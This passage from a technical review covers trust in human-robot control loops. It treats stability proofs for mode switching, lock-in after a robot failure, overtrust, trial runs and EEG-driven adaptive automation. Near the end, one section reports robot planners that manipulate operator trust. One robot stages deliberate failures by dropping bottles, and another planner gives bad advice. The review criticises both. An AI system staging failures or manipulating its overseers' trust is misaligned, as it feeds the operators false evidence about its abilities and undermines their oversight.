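Branicky's 1993 paper outlines another way to prove boundedness. If the system stays in each mode for a minimum time, and each mode brings any two possible states closer together in that time, the system approaches a fixed, bounded region whatever the order of the modes. In the trust example, this region lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

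Such a bound on a robot's position can be useful, because it may show that the robot stays on the road. A bound on trust adds little, since trust is already limited to a scale from 0 to 1. It also allows endless switching, the behaviour a designer would want to exclude.

### An average dwell time for a car and its driver

Kaustubh's master's thesis at Delft, *The design and analysis of steering interactions between automated vehicle and human* (2014), applied the average dwell-time theorem to a lane-changing car whose steering alternates between a program and a simulated driver. The driver model uses the road a fixed distance ahead to calculate the steering needed, then applies it through simulated muscles and reflexes.

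Kaustubh first looked for a common Lyapunov function based on the squares of the deviations and found that none exists for the two modes. The thesis therefore uses a separate function for each mode and calculates

average dwell time = ln(μ) / [2(λs − λp)].

This has the same form as ln(μ)/λ. Deviations in each mode shrink at a rate of at least λs, and λp is the decay rate after accounting for switching. The factor of 2 appears because the functions depend on squared deviations. To find μ, Kaustubh divided the largest number describing the two functions' steepness by the smallest, which may overstate how much V can rise at a switch.

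The result was 5.13 seconds. Kaustubh then set the time in automated mode to 1.5 seconds, based on the minimum reaction time of a driver. For the two modes to average at least 5.13 seconds, manual mode has to last at least

2 × 5.13 − 1.5 = 8.76 seconds.

As with the unequal timers described earlier, a driver could take over soon after the automation started but would then have to keep control for almost nine seconds.

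In a simulation at 100 km/h, the driver's steering became aggressive and the car's sideways acceleration oscillated when the mode changed every second. In a second simulation at the same speed, the automation steered for 5 seconds, the driver for 15 and the automation for another 10. The steering forces and acceleration rose at the bends of the lane change and then died away.

This comparison is consistent with the theorem but does not test the figure of 5.13 seconds, because one dwell time was far below it and the other far above. The slower schedule also let the driver complete the lane change without interruption, which could explain some of the improvement. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for stability, so switching faster than its limit does not necessarily cause instability.

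The proof makes strong assumptions about the human driver. The driver model has a fixed gain and a fixed look-ahead distance of 15 metres, whereas pilots are known to raise their gain when a task becomes demanding. In Kaustubh's tests of the model, a higher driver gain made the steering more oscillatory. The dwell time would have to be recalculated for a different driver.

Because the program and the driver have different internal states, Kaustubh added the missing states to each mode so that both modes had the same number. The enlarged modes failed the basic test for stability, so Kaustubh added fast dynamics that push the inactive controller's states to zero. This assumes that the driver's steering effort disappears almost immediately when the automation takes over, but a real driver might keep a grip on the wheel.

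The theorem cannot guarantee that the car stays in its lane, so Kaustubh also used verification software to search for safe values of the driver's gain and of the driver's and the program's look-ahead distances. The safety conditions limited how fast the car turned, how fast the steering wheel moved and how far the car strayed from its path (at most 0.3 metres in one set of tests). When the program's look-ahead distance was 64 metres, the steering and the car's direction oscillated heavily.

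A timer triggers every switch in this system, regardless of trust. The result could also apply to a rule that switches based on trust, as long as the switching met the average dwell-time condition. The trust cycle in the two-mode model would easily meet it, because each phase lasts about five minutes. The car's motion could therefore be provably stable even if control kept switching between human and robot indefinitely.

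### Steady-state analysis and passivity

Saeidi and Wang developed software that uses a model of trust and self-confidence to help an operator choose between manual and autonomous control of a mobile robot. They analysed how the software would affect the robot's performance and the operator's workload in the steady state, then tested it with people. It generally improved performance and reduced workload compared with leaving the choice entirely to the operator, and participants generally preferred it.

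This steady-state analysis includes trust, but it doesn't prove stability. It gives the conditions that hold once the loop has settled, without showing that the loop will settle. For example, the two-mode model with a single threshold has steady averages even though its mode changes constantly. The tests with people provide evidence that the software was useful, which neither a steady-state analysis nor a stability proof could provide.

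Saeidi and colleagues (2017) used another method, passivity, for a system in which an operator guides a group of robots by steering one of them, the leader. The operator moves a control device that transmits forces back from the robots, and the software selects the leader according to trust. A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has stored and received. Two passive systems joined in a feedback loop form another passive system, so the loop cannot create energy that would drive an oscillation.

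Changing the leader can break this rule. Suppose the software connects the control device to the leader through a simulated spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre. If it selects a new leader whose position differs by 0.1 metres on the scale of the device, the spring is suddenly stretched by that distance and holds

½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1 joule

of energy that nobody supplied. Repeated changes could keep pumping energy into the operator's hand. Software can prevent this by keeping an account of the energy that friction has removed, and by delaying a change of leader until the account can cover it. (This is a general illustration, with invented numbers.)

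In such a system, trust determines who leads but is not part of the energy. Passivity limits how much a change of leader affects the forces and motion, but it does not limit how many changes fluctuating trust may cause. Passivity proofs for such devices also commonly assume that the operator is passive, which is more plausible for a relaxed hand than for someone actively fighting an oscillation. But the assumption covers any style of steering that adds no net energy, which is an advantage over Kaustubh's fixed driver model.

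### The small-gain condition

Small-gain proofs rely on the fact that a disturbance will die away if it always shrinks on each trip around the loop, even if there are delays along the way.

Consider again a trust loop in which P is 0.4 and T0 is 0.8, but the robot's share of control now rises gradually from zero to one as trust rises across a range of width m, centred on 0.6. A small rise in trust, x, increases the robot's share by x/m. This lowers the level that trust is moving towards by 0.4x/m. The amplification round the loop is therefore 0.4/m. With trust changing at a rate of 0.1 per minute, the loop tolerates these delays:

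| Width of the range | Amplification | Longest delay before oscillations persist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 2.1 minutes |
| 0.10 | 4 | 4.7 minutes |
| 0.20 | 2 | 12 minutes |
| More than 0.40 | Below 1 | No limit |

The small-gain condition holds only in the last row. The other three loops are also stable if the delay is short enough, so a loop can fail the condition without oscillating.

A single threshold is like a range of zero width. The slightest change in trust can shift all control between the human and the robot, so the amplification is infinite and no small-gain proof is possible.

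### A proof with trust inside the loop

*An Event-Triggered Framework for Trust-Mediated Human-Autonomy Interaction* (Williams, Chapman and Manzie, 2024) includes trust in the state whose stability it proves. In its feedback loop, a status interface reports the results of the robots' work to the operator. The operator estimates the robots' performance, and this estimate changes the operator's trust. Trust then influences the operator's next command, which a second interface passes to the robots.

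Each of the two interfaces sends a new value only when the last one it sent has become too inaccurate and a minimum interval has passed. The two can update at different times. This scheme is meant to leave the operator free for other work while little is changing, and the minimum intervals prevent an infinite number of updates in a finite time.

These intervals have nearly the opposite role to a dwell time. Under the average dwell-time theorem, a longer wait is safer because the effect of a switch has time to die away. Here, a longer wait between updates leaves the robots or the operator acting on more outdated values. The theorem by Williams, Chapman and Manzie requires both minimum intervals to be above zero but below an upper limit.

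The proof uses one Lyapunov function, Vp, for the robots and the error in their reported status. A second, Vc, covers the operator's estimate of performance, the operator's trust and the error in the command that the robots are following. Both functions have to meet several conditions:

- Vp falls whenever it is large enough compared with Vc, and Vc falls whenever it is large enough compared with Vp.
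- An update never increases either function.
- The combined amplification round the loop stays below one.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose that Vp falls whenever it is above 0.5 times Vc, and that Vc falls whenever it is above 1.5 times Vp. If Vp starts at 1, it can keep Vc as high as 1.5. A Vc of 1.5 can keep Vp only as high as 0.75, which can keep Vc only as high as about 1.1, and so on down to zero. If the second factor were 3 instead of 1.5, the product of the two factors would rise from 0.75 to 1.5, and these conditions would no longer guarantee that a disturbance dies away.

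The proof rescales Vc and combines the two functions by taking whichever is larger. This combined function falls between updates and does not rise at them. The proof must also limit how often updates can occur. Among any three updates, at least two come from the same interface, so the first and third are separated by at least the shorter of the two minimum intervals. If both intervals are one second, at most 21 updates can occur in ten seconds. This limit has the same form as Hespanha and Morse's, with a chatter bound of one.

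The theorem shows that the robots, the operator's estimate of performance and trust all approach their target values from any starting point, and that a small initial disturbance stays small. Unlike the proofs based on dwell time, this result covers trust itself.

The theorem's assumptions exclude many of the loops described so far. They require the operator's command to change smoothly with trust, which rules out a threshold that hands over all control at once. When the assumptions hold, the whole system approaches the same target from any starting state. This rules out loops with a limit cycle and loops with lock-in, where which of two outcomes occurs depends on history. The theorem can therefore confirm that a suitable smooth loop settles, but it cannot show how to choose a hysteresis band for a two-mode robot.

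Even for smooth loops, the conditions are hard to check. Williams, Chapman and Manzie call them conservative and say that finding the necessary functions analytically is challenging for all but the most trivial systems. For more complex systems, they suggest using the ideas behind the conditions to guide the choice of settings, but this does not prove stability.

### The swarm simulation

Williams, Chapman and Manzie tested their approach in a simulation in which ten robots search for ten survivors. The robots move in a ring, and the simulated operator sets the ring's radius, with the same trade-off between detection and coverage as in the experiment with 51 people. The operator never drives the robots, so the simulation has no manual mode.

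The operator's estimate of performance, P, gives a weight of 0.9 to the proportion of survivors found and 0.1 to how closely the robots stay together. Trust and the desired radius then follow two simple rules:

dT/dt = 0.5(P − T)

radius = 1.5 × T

The search started from three initial trust values, 0.01, 0.50 and 0.99, and used the same minimum interval for both interfaces. Trust and estimated performance reached the same final values from all three starts with intervals of 0.1 seconds and one second, but not with an interval of 20 seconds. In a run with one-second intervals, the operator's commands needed fewer updates as trust settled.

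The robots themselves did not settle completely. Their ring was following a moving path, and their average position trailed it by an amount that oscillated between 0 and 1.47. Raising the controller gain by a factor of ten reduced this oscillation by the same factor. Williams, Chapman and Manzie expect that a controller with knowledge of the path could remove it.

The paper presents the runs with short intervals as validating the theorem, but part of the convergence is built into the task. A survivor who has been found stays found, so the main part of the performance score can never fall. Trust would tend towards a high value in any search that eventually found everyone, even if the operator never changed the radius. In the failed run with 20-second intervals, trust may have missed its target for a reason other than unstable feedback. The status interface adds to its record of survivors only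 when it takes a sample, so with long intervals the robots could pass a survivor between samples without getting credit.

The simulated operator's trust also changes much faster than that of the people in the search experiment by Gao and colleagues. The trust equation has a time constant of two seconds, while the values fitted in that experiment were 30 to 90 minutes. If trust changed that slowly, an interval of 20 seconds might be harmless, but a run would need to last hours to show whether trust settled.

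Finally, trust in the simulation rises and falls at the same speed. Williams, Chapman and Manzie acknowledge that a linear model like this cannot reproduce the rapid loss and slow recovery of trust seen in people, and note that their framework also accepts nonlinear models. Williams and colleagues later fitted a model with different equations for good and bad performance to data from 51 people. Using that model here would require checking the small-gain condition for each person's fitted values, because someone whose trust reacts more strongly to a failure adds more amplification to the loop.

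## How low trust keeps a robot out of use

The stability proof that includes trust does not apply to loops with lock-in. Lock-in starts when a failure lowers the operator's trust below the threshold for a takeover. The operator then takes control, so the robot no longer does anything on its own that could raise trust again. Even if an engineer repairs the fault or a software update makes the robot better than ever, the operator sees no sign of the change and keeps driving.

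### How one failure can end a robot's use

In the two-mode model, manual control never ends if trust stays constant while the operator drives. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) give some evidence that it does in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. They showed 222 people online videos of a robot arm clearing a table. Before each object, participants could let the robot pick it up or step in and do it themselves, and afterwards they rated their trust. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. When participants stepped in, trust stayed level or fell slightly. The task had only five objects, so the experiment cannot show whether trust drifts over hours or days.

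A single failure may be enough to start the process. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites a study of a system that automatically steers aircraft away from the ground, in which one pilot said a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, quote a participant whose robots stopped responding during a simulated search: "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Neither remark shows what people went on to do.

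If trust is frozen in manual mode and any failure takes it below the lower threshold, as in the earlier example where a failure halved trust, then a single failure puts a robot out of use permanently, and higher reliability only delays this. A robot that succeeds at 90% of its tasks has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of still being in use after 20 tasks. For a robot that succeeds at 99%, the chance is 82% after 20 tasks and 37% after 100.

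### The hot stove effect

The same thing happens with restaurants, investments and colleagues. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so they soon discover their mistake if a bad option starts well, but never do if they drop a good option after a bad start. Denrell and March showed that this biases people against risky or new options, and a recently delivered robot is often both.

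A learner can come to underrate an option without avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), Denrell considers a learner who tries an option twice, with payoffs that vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the average so far is positive, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The average of everything the learner has seen is then −0.141 on average instead of zero, and 59% of such learners end up with a negative average. This happens because ten further tries dilute a lucky start much more than one further try dilutes an unlucky one.

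The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical robot that succeeds at 80% of its tasks. Suppose each operator gives it two tasks, then ten more if both go well, but only one more if either goes badly. The success rates that individual operators observe would average 74%, or 69% if they gave the robot no more tasks after an early failure.

These people simply average what they have seen, which is not bad reasoning. Denrell proves that the bias remains if learners give more weight to recent results, under an update rule much like those in several of the trust models described earlier. When payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, which is the case Denrell analyses, even ideal Bayesian learners mostly end up too pessimistic, although their beliefs are correct on average.

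Software can have the same problem. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved that averages come out too low under a broad class of procedures that collect more data on whatever looks promising. One example is a clinical trial that assigns more patients to the treatments that do well early on. If a program estimated a robot's reliability from its work log, and the robot got less work when the estimate was low, the program would therefore tend to underestimate the robot's reliability. Nie and colleagues also developed a correction that reduced the bias in their tests.

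Denrell and March found that the effect weakens when people learn slowly, imprecisely or forgetfully, because they go back to options that once disappointed them. However, they also stay longer with options that really are poor. Trust that changes slowly therefore gives a good robot some protection against early bad luck, although it can cause oscillation in a loop with delays.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation that shows a milder form of the effect. A simulated operator looked for a target in aerial pictures with help from either an automated aid, which answered at once but was right only 70% of the time, or a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The simulated operator chose between them based on its memory of how earlier choices had turned out. Adding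 extra failures at random raised use of the commander from 28% to 40% in one version of the task. Concentrating the same number of failures in the first third of the trials reduced use of the aid even more. The simulated operator never abandoned the aid altogether, partly because random variation in its memory made it occasionally try the aid again.

### Distrust that nobody tests

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested a similar idea about trust between people. People find out when they have trusted a stranger unwisely, but usually not when they have wrongly refused to trust. According to *The Trust Gap*, psychologist Jeremy Dean's account of the study, each of 120 participants watched 56 short videos of other people and decided whether to hand each one €7.50. If they did, the money could grow to €30, which the other person could split or keep.

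Participants thought that 52% of the people in the videos would share the money, but 80% actually would. Handing over the money has an expected return of €7.80 at 52%, which makes it barely worthwhile, and €12 at 80%. Among participants who learned what the other person would have done even when they kept their own money, the estimate rose to 71%. Those who learned the result only after trusting someone remained more cynical, as did those who received no feedback.

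The participants were cynical before they had any feedback, so the experiment shows that one-sided feedback preserves distrust, not that it creates it. They also judged a series of strangers, whereas an operator usually works with the same robot repeatedly. Losing money to a person who chooses to keep it may also feel different from watching a machine drop something.

The evidence is weaker in games played with the same partner over many rounds, which are closer to the robot case. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants. How much the partner gave back was by far the strongest influence on how people's trust changed. Telling participants what would have happened if they had invested made no significant difference, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either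 direction. In many of these games, people could test a doubtful partner by investing a small sum, which may be why they learned well enough without the extra information.

Duncan and colleagues found a sign of the trap in 13 studies that manipulated first impressions of a partner's character. Participants with a bad first impression adjusted their investments less to the partner's actual behaviour, perhaps because they avoided the partner early on. The pattern did not hold across all 68 studies. Most partners in those 13 studies returned half the money or less, so the distrust was often justified.

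We can be more confident that the common mechanism applies to robots than that the effect is the same size. An operator who has stopped using a robot sees no new results from it, whatever the psychology. How long the distrust lasts depends on what else the operator can learn, for example from colleagues. But talking to colleagues may not help. Renata and Lee's *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* describes a computer model in which team members talked to each other about the automation and their levels of trust still diverged. Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs or a shared display of the automation's performance.

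### How high trust hides failures

In the opposite trap, a poor robot stays in use because, as Lee and See noted, operators with high trust check less and miss faults. Denrell's theorem also implies that people who gather less evidence after a good start end up, on average, with too high an opinion.

An illustration shows how far this could go. If a robot succeeds with probability r, and the operator checks a share c of its tasks and assumes that the rest went well, its apparent success rate is

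1 − c(1 − r).

A robot that succeeds 70% of the time appears to succeed 85% of the time if the operator checks half its tasks, and 97% if the operator checks a tenth. If the operator checks less as trust grows, so that the fraction of tasks checked is c = 1 − T, where T is trust, the apparent success rate is always above current trust. Trust therefore climbs to 1, even for a robot that fails most of the time.

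Some failures are obvious without any checking, such as a collision. If a share v of failures reveal themselves, trust settles at

r / [1 − (1 − r)(1 − v)].

With r = 0.7 and v = 0.2, that is 0.92. Such an operator will eventually see a failure, but their trust may then drop sharply. In the data from Chen and colleagues, trust fell further after a failure when it had been higher beforehand, so an operator could go from trusting the robot too much to not using it at all.

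*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with very reliable but imperfect automated aids did worse than people with none. Those with aids missed 55% of the events that the automation failed to report, and followed its wrong instructions almost every time.

The automation's own records may not help. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) gives the example of a system that records when someone gets access to their medicine. A carer may take that record as proof that the person swallowed it. Asking the user to confirm each step keeps them involved but adds work.

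A simple remedy is for the operator to check a fixed share of tasks, chosen at random, however well the robot seems to be doing, and to judge it only on those. For the robot that succeeds at 70% of its tasks, checking 20 would reveal about six failures. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) lists other ways to reduce excessive trust, such as showing people examples of the system's failures, its past performance and its known limitations.

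### Trial runs on low-risk tasks

A distrusted robot can return to use if it regularly gets a chance to work. In the earlier example of asymmetric trust, a robot needed five successes to recover from one failure. If a robot succeeds nine times in ten and must succeed five times in a row to return, it has a 59% chance of doing so in its first five trials. With one trial in every ten tasks, even the quickest return takes 50 tasks.

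The table shows how the number of successes required affects a good robot and a poor one, assuming that a failed trial resets the count and that trials continue at the same rate. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Successes required in a row | Passes first time, 90% reliable | Average wait, 90% reliable | Passes first time, 50% reliable | Average wait, 50% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 11 tasks | 50% | 20 tasks |
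| 3 | 73% | 37 tasks | 13% | 140 tasks |
| 5 | 59% | 69 tasks | 3% | 620 tasks |

A strict requirement mostly keeps the poor robot out of use, but it also leaves the good one idle for long periods. If one failure still ends autonomous mode, the good robot works for an average of ten tasks and then waits for 69, so it is in normal use only 13% of the time. Changing the rule for takeovers helps much more. If the operator takes over only after two failures in a row, the good robot works for an average of 110 tasks and is in use 61% of the time, while the poor one is in use about 1% of the time. This rule only makes sense where a second failure would do little harm.

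The operator also has to agree to the trials, which is easier when little is at stake. Chen and colleagues varied the stakes in a task where a robot cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The team earned 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. Dropping a bottle lost nothing, but dropping the can lost 4 points and breaking the glass lost 9. If the person stepped in, the team earned nothing. Letting the robot take the glass is therefore worthwhile only if the person thinks its chance of success is above 75%. The threshold for the can is 67%, and for a bottle any chance of success is enough.

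Researchers compared a robot that started with the bottles and left the glass until last with one that started with the glass. Among 201 people online, the bottles-first group stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Among 20 people working with a real robot, the bottles-first group stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. In both experiments, the bottles-first group also scored significantly more points.

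These are the most direct results on low-risk trials with robots, but the robot never failed in either experiment, so building trust could only help. Average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two orders. The benefit may have come from attempting the glass after trust had risen, not from raising trust overall. In real work, success on easy tasks may also be weak evidence of success on hard ones, since a robot that handles plastic bottles well may still break glasses.

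### Showing what the robot would have done

A robot that displays its planned action next to the operator's, as Xu's drone did, keeps giving the operator evidence of how it would act during manual control. Gao and Lee's simulation suggests that such evidence helps bring automation back into use. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment, information about the choices not made had a similar effect on trust between people.

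The operator needs to know whether the robot's action or their own would have turned out better, not just how they differ. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* reports experiments in which people chose between an adviser who was often right and one who often agreed with them. They chose the accurate adviser about 83% of the time when they learned the correct answers, but had no consistent preference when they didn't. By the same logic, an operator who sees only that the robot would have turned left while they turned right may count the disagreement against the robot, even if left was better.

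When the operator is in control, often nobody can say how the robot would have done. If it would have taken another corridor, that route might have been faster or blocked. Comparisons are more convincing when the result becomes clear whoever is in control, such as whether the robot had detected an obstacle that the operator later met.

Giving operators more information may also change their reported trust more than their use of the robot. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes a study in which feedback on performance raised people's reported trust, but their use of the system did not match it.

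### Planners that count the value of a trial

An allocation rule that considers only the next task can create lock-in by itself. The earlier calculation with unequal losses, 1 for leaving a sound robot idle and 9 for using a faulty one, ignored what a trial would reveal. Suppose that the robot is faulty with probability q, that one trial would show for certain whether it is, and that N tasks remain. A trial is then worthwhile when

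(1 − q)N > 9q.

If the chance of a fault is 50%, trying the robot is worthwhile when more than nine tasks remain, and that threshold rises to 81 tasks if the chance is 90%. A real trial is less conclusive than this calculation assumes, so the true thresholds would be higher.

Like Optimo, Chen and colleagues' software keeps a probability for each possible level of trust. It uses seven levels and updates their probabilities when the person steps in or holds back. It then chooses the order of objects with the highest expected reward over the whole task, taking into account how each result will change trust and how trust will change the person's behaviour. The software does this with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when part of the situation is hidden.

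The software calculated that the robot should start with the bottles, because the person would let it take a bottle even at low trust. This order was not programmed in advance. In a further simulation, in which the robot would probably drop the glass, the software started with the can to find out how much the person trusted the robot.

The planner depends on an accurate model of when people step in, but adding trust to that model improved its fit to the data only slightly. The planner also assumes that the robot's abilities never change, so it would need to be extended to handle the case at the start of this section, in which the robot has improved since the operator stopped using it.

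### Autonomy that follows trust

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, argue that robots should build and repair the operator's trust as well as adapt to it. Giving a robot only as much autonomy as the operator trusts it with helps avoid surprising the operator. But if trust is low, perhaps only because the robot is unfamiliar, the operator has to direct it closely and the team loses the benefit of what it can do.

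The two-mode equations show how matching could slow recovery. In this illustration, the robot's share of the decisions equals trust, so evidence about it also arrives in proportion to trust:

dT/dt = aT(P − T).

With P = 0.8 and a = 0.1 per minute, trust takes 43 minutes to rise from 0.1 to 0.65 under gradual matching, compared with 15 minutes if the robot has full control throughout. Starting from 0.01, the rise takes 73 minutes instead of 17, and if trust starts at zero, it never rises. Gradual matching is therefore better than a switch that leaves the robot idle, but very low trust can last a long time.

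Li and Zhang tested their approach with 16 students in a simulated earthquake rescue involving two robots. They defined a robot's autonomy as the probability that it would stick to its own plan when the student's instruction conflicted with that plan. The software estimated trust from the student's commands. At the start, and after anything that damaged trust, the robots could explain their decisions, apologise or ask for confirmation. Otherwise, autonomy followed estimated trust.

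Almost every mission with this system ended without a gas explosion. Significantly more missions did so than in the comparison condition, and students sent fewer commands. All 16 students preferred the system, although two said people should still be able to override the robots or stop using them.

The experiment does not show that matching autonomy to trust is a mistake. In the comparison condition, autonomy stayed fixed at a level based on the trust each student had reported after practice, so it did not adjust as trust changed. Li and Zhang's system used matching in stable periods but also added explanations and repair messages, so it is impossible to tell which part helped. The game also favoured independent robots, because only they could detect the leaking gas.

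Webb and Hunt propose a different aim, trust satisficing, which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs less trust than a drone flying near civilians. When trust is too low for the task, the team can try to raise it or give a person more control so that less trust is required. When trust is too high for what the robot can do, the team can reduce it, for example with a timely warning.

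Lowering the trust required to use a robot could prevent lock-in if the robot still does part of the work. For example, a robot might need a trust of 0.65 to drive alone but only 0.4 to drive while the operator approves each turn. At a trust of 0.5, it would still drive, and the operator could judge the results. If the lower level were full remote control, the operator would have none of the robot's own driving to judge, and the lock-in would remain.

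The proposal is a framework that nobody has compared with other approaches in a controlled test. Its main experimental support is a 22-person study of how to measure trust, which found that changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt also propose reviewing the logs after each mission and simulating what would have happened if the team had acted differently. This could give an idle robot some credit it would otherwise miss, though the same doubts about events that never happened apply.

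### When the distrust is right

All these ways out face the objection that the operator may be right to distrust the robot. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) treats both blind trust and blind distrust as errors, which does not rule out justified distrust. Distrust can be sensible even when it is slightly inaccurate. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* quotes Fetchenhauer and colleagues on the idea that people may underestimate how trustworthy others are because misplaced trust is the worse mistake, or "better safe than sorry". An operator whose robot could injure someone has the same reason for caution.

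This is a strong argument against making trust itself the goal, but a weaker one against trials. A fair trial can also confirm that the robot performs poorly, as it usually does for the 50% robot in the table. The operator then loses a few low-risk tasks but has better grounds for distrust. Where even one failure would be unacceptable, testing has to happen elsewhere, such as on a closed course.

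Manipulation is a harder problem for planners that calculate how their actions affect trust. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) describes a robot that first behaves as people expect, then uses the trust it has gained to act in more efficient ways that they may not understand. *ToP-ToM* (2023) discusses a model in which people with low trust do the opposite of what the robot advises. A planner that uses this model can achieve its goal by giving bad advice, which harms the relationship in the long run.

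Chen and colleagues' simulated robot failed on purpose when it was likely to break the glass and the person seemed to trust it too much. It dropped bottles so that the person would step in before it reached for the glass. This robot scored −1.36 on average, while a version that tried to maximise trust scored −1.65, which is good evidence that more trust is not always better. Chen and colleagues used deliberate failures because the arm could not speak, so a robot that can display a warning could honestly warn the person instead.

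Changing what the planner is rewarded for does not fully solve the problem. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites earlier findings that planning only for the task can lower trust, while planning only for trust worsens task performance. One suggested compromise is to give the robot a reward for gaining trust that shrinks over time, but the robot still benefits from being trusted more than it deserves. It is safer to reward the planner for narrowing the gap between the operator's trust and the robot's measured reliability, because the planner then has no reason to push trust above that reliability.

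Forbidding the planner to fail on purpose would also help. Deliberately dropping a bottle gives the operator false evidence about what the robot can do, whereas starting with a bottle gives true, if narrow, evidence, and the operator can still refuse to let the robot touch the glass. Staged failures also undermine the planner's model, which assumes that people judge the robot by its performance and do not expect it to deceive them. Operators who learned that some failures were staged would have reason to doubt the successes too.

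## What experiments report about frequent mode switching

A distrusted robot may stay idle and never change mode, or control may pass between the robot and the operator several times a minute. Experiments have examined how such rapid switching affects people, but most triggered the switches with a timer, a performance score or a physiological signal rather than trust. They are therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of switching than about whether a trust loop would oscillate.

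### Switching on a fixed schedule

Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, described how software could keep taking over a task and giving it back. The software takes over when the pilot is overloaded and returns the task when the load falls, but the effort of resuming it overloads the pilot again. They called this "automation cycling". Earlier researchers had rarely studied periods of automation shorter than 10 minutes.

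In an experiment on how mode switching affects pilots, six pilots with an average of 3,708 flying hours kept a moving cursor on a target while managing fuel levels and watching a set of lights and gauges. A timer switched the cursor task between automatic and manual control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, at three levels of difficulty. Each of the nine combinations lasted five minutes.

In an experiment by Scallen and colleagues, pilots tracked the target best when control changed every 15 seconds, and significantly better than when it changed every 60. The researchers had expected the shortest cycles to be the most disruptive. The pilots reported somewhat more time pressure and mental effort with the short cycles, but these differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Cycle length did not affect the other two tasks.

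The benefit probably came from shorter turns at manual control, not from the switching itself. Scallen and colleagues found that tracking in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control was equally good at all three cycle lengths. The extra error in the longer cycles built up later in each turn. Just after a handover, however, pilots tended to manage fuel less well when tracking was difficult, and three of the five who completed a questionnaire said they could not immediately track at their best.

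According to the published summary, excessively short cycles are disruptive, but the tracking results do not support this for 15-second cycles. Scallen and colleagues also recommended a minimum time between switches to prevent destructive oscillation. This precaution is sensible, but their experiment does not show how long the minimum should be, because the shortest interval gave the best tracking. It also could not show whether oscillation would occur, because the pilots' actions did not affect the timing of the switches.

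### Loops driven by brain activity

Researchers at NASA and Old Dominion University built loops in which the operator's state affected when the mode switched. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and used it to calculate an index of the operator's engagement. The most successful index divided the power of fast beta waves by the combined power of slower alpha and theta waves.

Under negative feedback, the software automated a tracking task when the person's engagement was rising and returned it to them when engagement was falling. If manual work raises engagement and passive monitoring lowers it, this should keep engagement near a middle level. Positive feedback reversed the rule. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, who designed the system, predicted that negative feedback would produce more switches than positive feedback, and it did in a test with six people. They treated frequent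 switching as a sign that the loop was working.

Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the test with 36 people, 12 for each of three indices. They completed three 16-minute trials, with the feedback alternating between negative and positive every four minutes. Negative feedback consistently produced more switches with the index combining beta, alpha and theta. Results with the other two indices were inconsistent, tending slightly toward more switches under positive feedback. Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2000) again found more switches under negative feedback in later experiments.

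Reversing the feedback tests whether the loop itself causes switching. If the mode had no effect on the index, the index would rise and fall equally often under either rule, and the number of switches would be the same. A consistent difference therefore suggests that mode changes affected the person's brain activity, which then triggered further changes. This is the best evidence here that feedback through a person can increase mode switching, although the feedback depended on the person's engagement, not their trust.

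The extra switching did not harm performance. Freeman had tracking data for 18 of the participants, whose average error was 8% lower under negative feedback (11.07 compared with 12.03). Only one index consistently produced more switches, but the improvement did not depend significantly on the index, so more frequent switching is unlikely to explain the better tracking.

Two later experiments used yoked participants to separate the effect of the timing of switches from the effect of their number. Each yoked participant received the same sequence of modes as a partner whose EEG controlled the system, but the yoked participant's own EEG had no effect. In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (2001), Prinzel, Pope and colleagues divided 36 people into a group whose own EEG controlled the mode, a yoked group and a group with a random sequence of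 switches. The first group had the lowest tracking error and reported the lowest workload, so well-timed switches seemed to help more than the same number of badly timed ones.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, did not find the same benefit. Their participants had to manage fuel and watch for failures of an automated monitor as well as track a target. Among the 36 people they analysed, those whose own EEG set the timing did not differ significantly from the yoked group in performance or workload. The system did seem to help participants who were inclined to be complacent about automation remember their instrument readings.

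Automatic mode lasted an average of 10 seconds at a time in that experiment. The software averaged the EEG over 20 seconds, so the index lagged by about 10 seconds. In the earlier model with constant rates and a single threshold, switching caused by delay alone keeps each mode active for longer than the delay. An average of only 10 seconds therefore suggests that something else, such as random variation in the EEG, caused some of the switches. This evidence is not conclusive, because engagement may not change at constant rates.

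### Switching by the operator or by performance
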